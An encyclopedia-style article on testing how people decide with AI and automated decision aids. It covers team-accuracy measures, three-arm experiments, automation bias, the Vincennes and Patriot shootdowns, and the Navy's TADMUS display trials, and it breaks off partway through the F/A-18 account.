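# Human-systems integration testing of AI decision aids

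## What changes when the test includes the person

Human-systems integration testing of AI decision aids measures how well people make decisions when AI software advises them. A decision aid gives a person a recommendation, ranking, classification or picture of the situation, and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use these aids to identify aircraft, plan operations and pick out targets, and hospitals use them to read scans. The operator is the person who uses the aid to do the job, such as a watch officer, planner or analyst. Human-systems integration (HSI) means designing and testing technology together with the people, training and procedures it depends on. The Pentagon has its own HSI guidance.

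There are two ways to test a decision aid. A model-alone test scores the model's outputs against known answers, with no operator involved. A team test scores the decisions operators make while using the aid. The model-alone test is cheaper and easier to repeat, but the same software can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on the technical artifact and neglected how it fits together with its operators.

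### An aid that identifies aircraft

Consider a watch officer on a warship who has to work out what each aircraft on the radar is. Software takes a contact's speed, altitude, course and radio replies and puts a label beside it on the screen: hostile or not hostile. The officer reads the label along with everything else on the display, listens to reports from the crew, and has perhaps a minute to choose between leaving the contact alone, warning it by radio and preparing to fire. (The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a stripped-down version of this job, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft.)

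Military writers often describe work like this with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, used it to describe how a fighter pilot or commander makes decisions. The watch officer observes the contact, orients by working out what it is and what it is doing, decides on a response, and acts by giving an order. Then the contact reacts and the loop starts again. The aid does part of the orienting by labeling the contact, but the officer still has to fit that label to the rest of the evidence, decide, and act.

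A model-alone test of this aid would run it on recorded contacts whose identity the testers already know. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. The aid correctly labels 40 of the hostile aircraft and misses 10, and it labels 90 of the 950 harmless ones as hostile. Its accuracy is 90% (900 of 1,000), its miss rate is 20% (10 of 50) and its false-alarm rate is about 9.5% (90 of 950). A careful tester reports all three, because accuracy alone is very misleading when hostile aircraft are rare. A program that labeled every contact "not hostile" would be 95% accurate and miss all 50 hostile aircraft. And although this aid is 90% accurate, only 40 of its 130 hostile labels are correct, fewer than one in three.

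Before a correct label can lead to a correct decision, the officer has to notice it among the other things on the screen and understand what it means. For example, "hostile" could mean that the aircraft failed to answer a radio query or that it is flying an attack profile. The officer also has to believe the label enough to give up a contrary hunch, and act on it in time. Any of these four steps can fail even when the model performs perfectly. If each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure leads to a wrong decision, the officer will get only about 92% of the correctly labeled contacts right (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92). When the label is wrong, the officer needs a reason to doubt it and time to check.

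### The team-accuracy formula

A team test can capture both situations if the tester sorts the cases by whether the aid was right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *s* the share the operator gets right when the aid is right, and *c* the share the operator gets right when the aid is wrong. Then:

**team accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × c**

The first term counts good advice that ended in a good decision. The second counts bad advice that the operator caught. A model-alone test measures only *a* from the formula.

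Suppose the aid is right on 90% of contacts, and the officers get 92% of contacts right when the aid is right and 30% when it is wrong. Team accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.828 + 0.030 = 0.858. If the same officers score 0.85 without the aid, using it raises their accuracy by less than one percentage point, and they do about four points worse with it than the aid would do alone.

Out of 1,000 contacts, the officer and the aid together get 142 wrong. In 72 of those, the label was right but the officer still got the case wrong, and in the other 70 the label was wrong and the officer went along with it. It would therefore be about equally fair to complain that operators trust the aid too much or that they trust it too little. To match the aid's own 90%, the officers would have to catch 72% of its errors instead of 30%, or get about 97% of the correctly labeled contacts right instead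 of 92%.

Improving the model would improve the team's decisions, but by a smaller amount. If *a* rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while *s* and *c* stay the same, the team's accuracy rises from 0.858 to 0.889, a gain of about three points from a five-point improvement in the model. But *s* and *c* may not stay the same, because an officer who sees fewer errors may well stop looking for them.

The formula also shows why a single accuracy figure for the team can hide something going wrong. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, one point of *s* counts for as much as nine points of *c*, simply because there are nine times as many cases behind it. Anything that makes operators agree with the aid more often, on right and wrong advice alike, will therefore tend to push the average up while more of the aid's errors get through. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*,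 caught this happening. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI whose accuracy they had fixed at 75%, and they varied how much of the AI's reasoning each group saw. Here are the two groups at the extremes:

| What participants saw | *s* | *c* | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Verdict, separate assessments of photos and specifications, and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

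Team accuracy rose by five points with the richer display, but participants had become more willing to follow advice, not better at telling good advice from bad. The fall in *c* across all four groups was too small to distinguish from chance, but showing the separate assessments lowered it detectably, from 41.9% to 35.8%. This trade-off may be acceptable for used cars but terrible for a watch officer, whose errors with a wrong label include firing on an airliner. A team test should therefore report *s* and *c* separately, each broken down by hostile and harmless aircraft. Because a good aid is seldom wrong, testers will have very few cases for measuring *c* unless they deliberately plant some wrong outputs.

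### Why the comparison needs three arms

A full test of a decision aid has three arms, or conditions under comparison: the person alone, the aid alone, and the person with the aid. All three use the same cases or equally hard ones. Interpreting the worked example required a score from each arm. The officers scored 0.85 alone, the aid scored 0.90 alone, and the officers with the aid scored 0.858.

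Without an aid-alone arm, a small gain for the operators looks like a success, and the test misses that the aid scores four points higher on its own. A person-alone arm is also needed to tell whether the aid helped. The used-car experiment gave all its participants AI advice, so although each group scored below the AI's 75%, the results cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without it.

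The person-alone arm is also useful if the tester splits its results in the same way, by whether the aid got each case right. Suppose officers without the aid correctly identify 60% of the contacts that the aid gets wrong. If they score 0.85 overall, they must correctly identify about 88% of the others. Suppose that giving them the aid raises the 88% to 92%, which adds 3.8 correct identifications per hundred contacts, but cuts the 60% to 30%, which loses 3. The net gain is only 0.8 points because two much larger effects nearly cancel out. Knowing the size of each effect is far more useful to a designer than knowing only that the aid "made little difference".

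Testing the person and the aid separately is no substitute for testing them together, because the pair's performance often does not fall between the two separate results. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield and varied how the human and AI divided the work of spotting mines and choosing roads. Changing only this division changed the results significantly while technical performance stayed the same, and the combinations did not fall between the human-only and AI-only cases. The simulation represented humans as rules, so it shows what can happen but does not measure real operators. Experiments with people have also found that pairs can perform better or worse than either member alone. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment on a fast-changing control task, people and automation that generated options jointly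 performed worse than either did alone.

The opposite result also occurs, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of success. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when the pair beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that knowing when to trust one's own judgment over the aid's depends on being good at the task.

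| Task | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with aid | The pair beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification (worked example) | 85% | 90% | 85.8% | the person only |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | both |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | the person only |

The same pattern appeared across the 106 experiments in their review. When people were better than the AI, the pair tended to outperform both, and when the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. The watch officer in the example, at 0.85 against the aid's 0.90, is in the second situation, and more operators will be as models improve.

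*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the newest and largest count, pooling 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. AI agents carry out the review and keep it up to date, and it covers generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the effects, under 9%, came from experiments that also scored the AI by itself. The rest can't show whether the person added anything to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those 171 may also be unusual in other ways. The effects vary a great deal between experiments too, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular aid.

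*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises another objection to treating these averages as fixed. It argues that the 2024 review's pessimistic conclusion results from too little attention to human learning. If that is right, a test that scores officers' first hour with an unfamiliar aid will understate what they could do after a month of practice with feedback. That would also be a reason to treat training as part of the system under test, as HSI already recommends.

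There may be good reasons to keep the person even where a pair scores below the aid. Law or ethics may require a human decision, and Vaccaro and her colleagues accept beating the person alone as a sensible standard in such settings. The aid's 90% also came from recorded contacts, and an adversary may not behave like the recordings. The third arm measures the accuracy lost by keeping the person in that role and with that display, here about four points, and a commander can then ask whether a different arrangement would lose less. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report to the US Air Force, adds the previous version of the human-AI system as a baseline, alongside the human and the AI. That may be the most important comparison for an upgrade to an aid already in service.

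### Speed and accuracy together

None of the scores so far accounts for how long the officer took. When an aircraft is closing on a ship, a correct identification that comes too late is worth no more than a wrong one, and the simplest way to reflect this in a test is to score it as wrong. Suppose that officers without the aid identify 85 contacts in 100 correctly but are too late on 15 of those, and that officers with the aid identify about 86 correctly and are too late on only 4 of those. The aid then adds about one correct identification per hundred contacts if time is ignored, but about twelve if late answers count as wrong. Counting late answers as wrong can also lower the score of an aid that improves accuracy by giving officers more to read, because the reading takes time.

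Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured both quantities, and with all three arms. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and some had to give an answer of their own first and could then revise it. The AI alone would have scored 0.70. In the first of two experiments, 159 people worked partly without timers and partly with timers on the screen:

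| Condition | Score, no timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Score, with timer | Seconds per case, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | 0.59 | 41 |
| AI shown first | 0.74 | 48 | 0.72 | 39 |
| AI shown after own answer | 0.75 | 65 | 0.75 | 56 |

Showing the advice immediately and showing it after the person has answered produce about equal accuracy, and both beat the person or the AI alone. They differ in speed. Without timers, showing the advice immediately saved 17 seconds a case. With timers, people who had to answer before seeing the advice took 15 seconds longer than people with no AI. Dividing score by time, a rough but instructive measure, gives them about 0.80 points a minute, compared with 0.86 for people with no AI and 1.11 for people who saw the advice immediately. An officer with a queue of contacts would be better off getting the advice immediately.

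But some of that speed came from not checking the advice. Without timers, people who saw the advice first gave the AI's answer in 51% of the cases where it was wrong or only second-best, compared with 37% for people who answered for themselves first. In the second experiment, with 316 participants, time pressure significantly raised this rate among people who saw the advice first. Reporting only the time would make this look like pure efficiency, while reporting only the accuracy would hide the time saved.

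Extra time does not reliably improve accuracy either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the most persuasive explanations made people much slower, but people were hardly more or less accurate with any of the explanations than with a bare prediction. Much of the added agreement with the AI was on cases it had got wrong. An aid like that would fail on both speed and accuracy, but it would look successful in a test that recorded only how often people followed it.

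### What moves *s* and *c*

The formula measures how well the operators used the aid. To find out why they used it well or poorly, researchers use a few concepts from the study of human performance.

**Workload** is the demands of a task relative to the time and attention the operator has. A watch officer who could look into a doubtful label with two contacts on the screen may not even see it with twenty contacts and a radio call to answer. An aid can lower workload, but it can also raise it by giving the operator more to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators performed four cockpit-like tasks at once with automated help. A display that explained what the automation was doing and why increased their workload, although the researchers had predicted a decrease.

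**Situational awareness** is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An officer does all three when they see a contact descending, recognize that it is on the approach to an airport and expect it to turn toward the runway. An officer who has only read the word "hostile" has done none of this and will struggle to say what is wrong with the label. More information on the screen does not necessarily improve situational awareness. The aviators in the same experiment understood the situation and predicted how it would develop better with the plainer display.

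**Reliance** is whether the operator follows, checks or overrides the aid's output. An officer who sees "hostile" and calls the aircraft on the radio before doing anything else is checking. Reliance is hard to measure because agreement doesn't prove it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person may agree with the AI simply because both reached the same answer. Some experimenters therefore collect the person's answer before they show the advice. They can then compute the "switch fraction", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. However, asking for a first answer changes the task, as the alien doctors showed.

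How often people follow an aid also doesn't determine how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out the limits on decision accuracy for a given follow rate. The same reasoning applies to the watch officers. The aid is right on 90% of contacts, and they follow it on 90%. They score 100% if they override it on exactly the contacts it got wrong, but 80% if they override it only where it was right.

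**Automation bias** is following an automated output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The officer shows this bias when he or she accepts "hostile" although the contact is climbing along a published airline route. It affects experts as well as novices. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI estimates in view. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they dropped a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

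**Calibrated trust** is reliance that rises and falls with how well the aid performs in the conditions at hand. Suppose three quarters of the contacts are over open sea, where the aid is right 97% of the time, and a quarter are near a busy civilian air route, where it is right 70% of the time. The aid is then right about 90% of the time overall, and so is an officer who always follows it. An officer who follows it over open sea but identifies contacts near the air route unaided, with 85% accuracy, will score 94%, better than either the aid or the officer alone. Both officers use the same model, but the second knows where it fails. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites experimental work in which this kind of knowledge improved team performance while the AI's accuracy stayed constant.

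Calibration also affects how harshly to judge a low *c*. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects to the usual definition of good reliance, which is to accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, because it conflates estimating how likely the AI is to be right with choosing well given that estimate. An officer over open sea with no other evidence should follow an aid that is right 97% of the time, even though this means being wrong on three contacts in a hundred, and no training would fix those errors. Near the air route, with a timetable and a radio to call the aircraft, the officer could have caught the same mistake.

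## USS Vincennes and the Navy's decision-aid experiments

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The aircraft was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, but the ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. It had tracked the airliner correctly since take-off. The main account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

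Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before the flight took off. The captain, Will Rogers, also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, where military and civil aircraft shared the airport, and US commanders had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The first error was misidentifying the aircraft. Ships query aircraft by radio, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. At about 06:50 Greenwich time, however, the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His query unit did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. It stayed set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds, so the reply could have come from a military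 aircraft on the ground there. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

The second error concerned altitude. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Altitude on the tapes | What the crew said or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | Radio warning to the aircraft gave 7,000 ft |
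| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | Radio warning gave 10,000 ft, but two operators recalled a descent |
| 06:53 | 15 miles | 11,000 ft | An air controller recalled 7,700 ft |
| 06:54:22, launch | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | Three operators recalled between 6,000 and 8,000 ft |
| 06:54:43, impact | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The air controller recalled 7,800 ft |

The airliner climbed the whole way. Fogarty concluded that Rogers received correct altitudes until 06:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped track aircraft, began calling out a falling altitude on an internal voice circuit. Rogers turned the firing key 20 seconds later.

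The recollections in the last column should be read with caution. The 7,800 feet that the controller remembered was the airliner's real altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Fogarty's list of the channels the ship recorded also omits the internal circuit, so the evidence for the descent reports is testimony rather than a recording.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment off the desks. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off. He could not wait much longer because his missiles became less effective inside ten miles. General George Crist of US Central Command, who reviewed the findings,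 put the time for the final decision at less than a minute.

### Observing, orienting and deciding

The tapes amount to a model-alone test of the Aegis radar picture, and Aegis passed. In the team-accuracy formula, the crew's error counts against *s*, because the aid was right and they still got the case wrong.

The crew made two errors in the observe step of the OODA loop. The supervisor attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner, and the coordinator reported a descent while his own console showed a climb. Both false observations then spread by voice to people who had the correct data in front of them.

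Orienting failed because the crew kept the F-14 label after the evidence no longer supported it. The coordinator repeated the radio query himself and got only Mode III. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label was not changed. The crew had airline schedules at hand, but the flight was running 27 minutes late.

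On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members judged the same track to be an airliner carrying pilgrims. The captain of Sides saw it at 11,000 feet, decided that it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention to another aircraft. Trained people could therefore read the same track differently, although the comparison with Vincennes is uneven because Sides was not in the gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it.

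Rogers's decision to fire is harder to fault, given what he had heard, and the reviewers disagreed about whether better information would have changed it. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude error probably had not been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings.

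### Display, stress or command

Some evidence suggests that the displays contributed to the crew's mistake. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude. Smaller consoles showed it as a number, so an operator had to remember an earlier number to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, blame the mistake on this lack of altitude history. Fogarty recommended an option to put altitude on the large screens and a query unit that follows the selected aircraft. The firing controls also caused trouble. One operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times while the officer who had to authorize it struggled with the sequence.

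But the crew members who radioed the warnings had correctly read out altitudes of 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. Rogers's air-defense adviser had the altitude on the console directly in front of him and did not check it, so a clearer display of the number would not have helped him.

Stress and expectation are another possible explanation. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it. The direction of the errors supports this. The identification supervisor recalled the aircraft descending at 445 knots, when it was climbing at about 380. Careless misreading should produce errors in both directions, but these errors made the airliner look more like an attacker.

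However, the operators could hear one another, so their agreement is weak evidence, and later memories of the falling wreck may have biased them the same way. Fogarty also raised the more ordinary possibility that the coordinator called out distances, which really were falling, and his listeners mistook them for altitudes. The medical specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty said only that stress "may have played a major role".

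Crist put more weight on how Rogers had organized the crew. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defense officer to a seat beside him and had him handle radio reports as well. A less experienced officer took over the coordinating post, and Crist argued that this change cost the ship a double check on reports. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every report in battle and that a captain has to rely on his team.

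These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies: new displays, different training or another division of work. Investigators cannot tell from one accident how much each remedy would help, because the gunfight, the false label and the seating plan were all present at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these factors and hold the others constant.

### A display built around how officers decide

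Fogarty and Crist had both asked for something close to a team test. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how people perform at peak load. Fogarty proposed that some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, so that crews would have to hold fire as well as shoot.

The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego and a Navy training center in Orlando jointly ran the Navy's research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The program was meant to address both the Vincennes shootdown and the 1987 attack on USS Stark, whose captain had judged an approaching aircraft harmless before it attacked and killed members of his crew. An aid that only made officers slower to fire would have helped prevent another shootdown like the Vincennes's, but it would also have left ships more exposed to attacks like the one on the Stark.

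The designers began with research on how experienced people decide under pressure. Under classical decision theory, a person should list the options, weigh their merits and choose the best. Psychologists who studied "naturalistic" decision-making found that experts seldom work this way. In Gary Klein's recognition-primed model, an expert matches the features of a situation to earlier ones, recalls a response that worked, and may run through it mentally before acting. When the evidence conflicts, people build a story that explains it, as Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found with jurors.

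An analysis of 14 incidents in Aegis combat centers supported this account. Hutchins and her colleagues report that the analysis found 183 decisions, 103 of them about what was happening. Officers made about 87% of these by matching features and the rest by building a story. They compared several options in only 5% of the other 80 decisions, which were about what to do. The designers therefore concentrated on helping officers understand the situation.

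Officers decide by recognition, but that does not prove they should. The Vincennes crew quickly but wrongly identified the aircraft as an F-14. A display that only sped up recognition could speed up such mistakes, so the prototype also included a panel for questioning a first impression.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six panels:

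- **Track summary** gave a contact's current speed, altitude and course, with the software's assessment of it as a threat or not.
- **Track history** plotted altitude against distance over time, along with the reach of the contact's weapons and the ship's own. Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line.
- **Response manager** showed the earliest and latest useful moment for each required action, and which ones the crew had already taken.
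- **Basis for assessment** listed the evidence for and against a judgment, and the assumptions an officer had to accept in order to believe it.
- **Comparison to normal values** showed which of the contact's features fitted a typical threat.
- **Track priority list and alerts** ranked all the contacts that needed attention.

The designers preferred "status" displays, which show what is known, to "command" displays, which tell the user what to do. An officer about to fire would still want the reasons, and would have to work backward from a bare command to find them. The response manager combined the two by prompting actions and showing why each was due.

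None of this was machine learning. The software compared contacts with ranges and criteria that people had set in advance.

### What happened in the simulator

The researchers first measured how officers performed with the existing displays. Six pairs, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer (the captain's deputy for fighting the ship), worked in a simulated Aegis combat center. Navy personnel working for the researchers filled four supporting posts. Each pair faced four scenarios, each lasting about 25 minutes and including 11 to 14 contacts of interest, many of them ambiguous.

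The officers took only about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. Hutchins and her colleagues counted an average of 14 tactically significant errors, ranging from 9 to 22. Three Navy experts agreed closely when they ranked performances by number of errors. Two of the errors were engagements of aircraft, which counted as errors because the officers had skipped required steps such as a warning, not necessarily because they had engaged the wrong target.

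Some of the mistakes in these baseline tests resembled those made aboard the Vincennes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that officers confused one track number with another and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Because such errors occurred even in a laboratory, with no lives at risk, the tests strengthen the case that memory and display design contributed to the Vincennes error, though they cannot show how much these factors mattered on the day.

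Morrison and his colleagues then tested the prototype with eight expert teams. The teams trained with and without the prototype and ran two practice scenarios. Each team then ran two test scenarios with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order so that practice or an easy scenario would not favor one condition.

To measure participants' situational awareness, the researchers stopped at set times to ask them which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts scored whether the teams warned threats, illuminated them with radar or defended against them when the rules required it. The researchers also counted and classified what participants said to one another.

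| Measure | Result with the prototype | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, early and middle of scenario | More | Yes |
| Critical contacts identified, late | About the same | No |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More | Yes |
| Warnings and radar illumination | About the same | No |
| Rate of spoken exchanges of sensor data | Lower | Yes |
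| Share of talk that concerned critical contacts | Slightly higher | No |

Teams with the new displays identified contacts sooner. Teams with the old displays caught up by the end of the scenario, but by then they had fewer ways to respond. A test that measured identification only at the end would have shown no benefit.

Observers checked once a minute and found officers attending to the prototype in 66% of checks. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its usability at 4.16 out of 5. They used the panels for quick judgments most.

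Other results are harder to interpret. Teams may have talked less because officers no longer had to ask for basic facts, as the researchers suggest, but less talk could also mean fewer chances for someone to question a mistake. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would wait longer before taking provocative actions such as warnings, but the number of warnings and illuminations did not change. Several experts then argued that these were poor measures, because a captain who understood the situation well might rightly leave some contacts alone. They may be right, but testers should decide the right action for each contact before the runs begin.

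### What eight teams can establish

Each team worked both with and without the prototype, so differences in skill between teams did not distort the comparison. This made good use of a small sample, but eight teams can reveal only large and consistent effects. If the display made no difference and each team had an even chance of doing better with it, seven or more of the eight would still do better about 3.5% of the time (9 chances in 256). A modest benefit that helped five or six teams would be impossible to distinguish from luck.

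The evidence may also be weaker than the statistics make it look. For the drop in spoken sensor data, Morrison and his colleagues report *t*(15) = 2.16, which implies 16 paired observations. Only eight teams took part, so these observations were probably not all independent. The 5% threshold for *t* is 2.13 with 16 pairs but 2.36 with eight. Averaging the results by team would also change *t*, so the finding might still be significant, but the reported value only narrowly exceeds the lower threshold. The paper's text gives the direction of the main effects but not their size, and the researchers could not test the panels separately.

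The paper also does not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the error that had prompted the program. Sixteen runs in each condition would have been too few to compare anyway. If teams mistakenly shot down an airliner in 5% of runs, there would be about a 44% chance of seeing no such case in 16 runs (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). Officers rated the basis-for-assessment panel highly for avoiding such engagements, but their ratings are opinions rather than a measured effect.

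The experiment supports only the conclusion that, in demanding simulated scenarios, experienced officers noticed important contacts sooner and defended their ships more promptly with the prototype. It leaves open whether this would hold at sea, with gunfire, fear and a full crew. The abstract also suggests that the prototype lowered workload, but the reported results include no direct measure of it.

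### What carries over to learned models

TADMUS is still a good early model of a team test. The researchers studied how officers failed before they designed the aid. They then tested real officers, compared the same teams with and without the aid, took the answer key from independent experts, and asked questions while the situation was still developing. These methods do not depend on how the software works, so a tester could use all of them for an aid built on machine learning.

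The experiments' treatment of software errors is harder to apply to learned models. An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out which contacts it will misjudge. If the rule treats low, fast aircraft as threats, a low, fast airliner is an obvious test case. A learned model may fail on combinations that nobody thought to test, and its errors may change when its developers retrain it. Each version therefore needs a large test of the model alone, and operators may need retesting after an update.

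Explanations also need separate checks. The basis-for-assessment panel showed the data the software had used, but a learned model can list plausible reasons that have little to do with its output.

The largest gap is in the comparison. Morrison and his colleagues did not test the aid alone, which made sense for a display meant mainly to present data. But their software also labeled contacts as threats or non-threats, and they did not separate cases where the labels were right from cases where they were wrong. Their results therefore give neither *s* nor *c*. A test of a learned aid needs both, so it needs seeded errors, which are wrong outputs planted for the test. The Vincennes crew could have avoided their mistake about altitude by trusting the machine, whereas the Patriot missile crews of 2003 had to recognize that theirs was wrong.

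## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defense system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft that the software had classified as enemy missiles. They shot down a British Tornado early on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The aid itself was wrong in both cases, so these errors lower *c* in the team-accuracy formula, unlike the Vincennes crew's error.

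US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were the friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of how its crews came to make these mistakes. (MANPRINT is the Army's HSI program.)

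The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. If the software misclassified an aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and roughly three in ten of its missile warnings would be wrong.

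### From radar track to launch

In a Patriot battery, two operators sit at screens in a truck-mounted control station. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew sees these classifications as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

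Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, which makes it a decision aid in the ordinary sense. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic logic to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

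### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarizes an inquiry that had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from Britain and the United States.

The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's computer compared the plane's flight path with criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Those criteria covered many models from around the world instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado fitted them. The crew's display showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The station queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer, and the crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

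When the crew relied on the lack of an IFF reply, they were reusing evidence that the computer had already counted as a sign of a hostile missile, so the IFF query was a weaker check than it seemed. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power would not have answered Mode 1 either.

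The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly.

Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its path changed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says less than 10 seconds. Neither explains when the clock starts, so they may be timing different things. The difference still matters to anyone designing a test, because a minute might be enough to ask another unit about the track and 10 seconds is not. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence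 and held that the crew had followed its procedures.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. This was dangerous because, with the system still in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers was also an order to fire.

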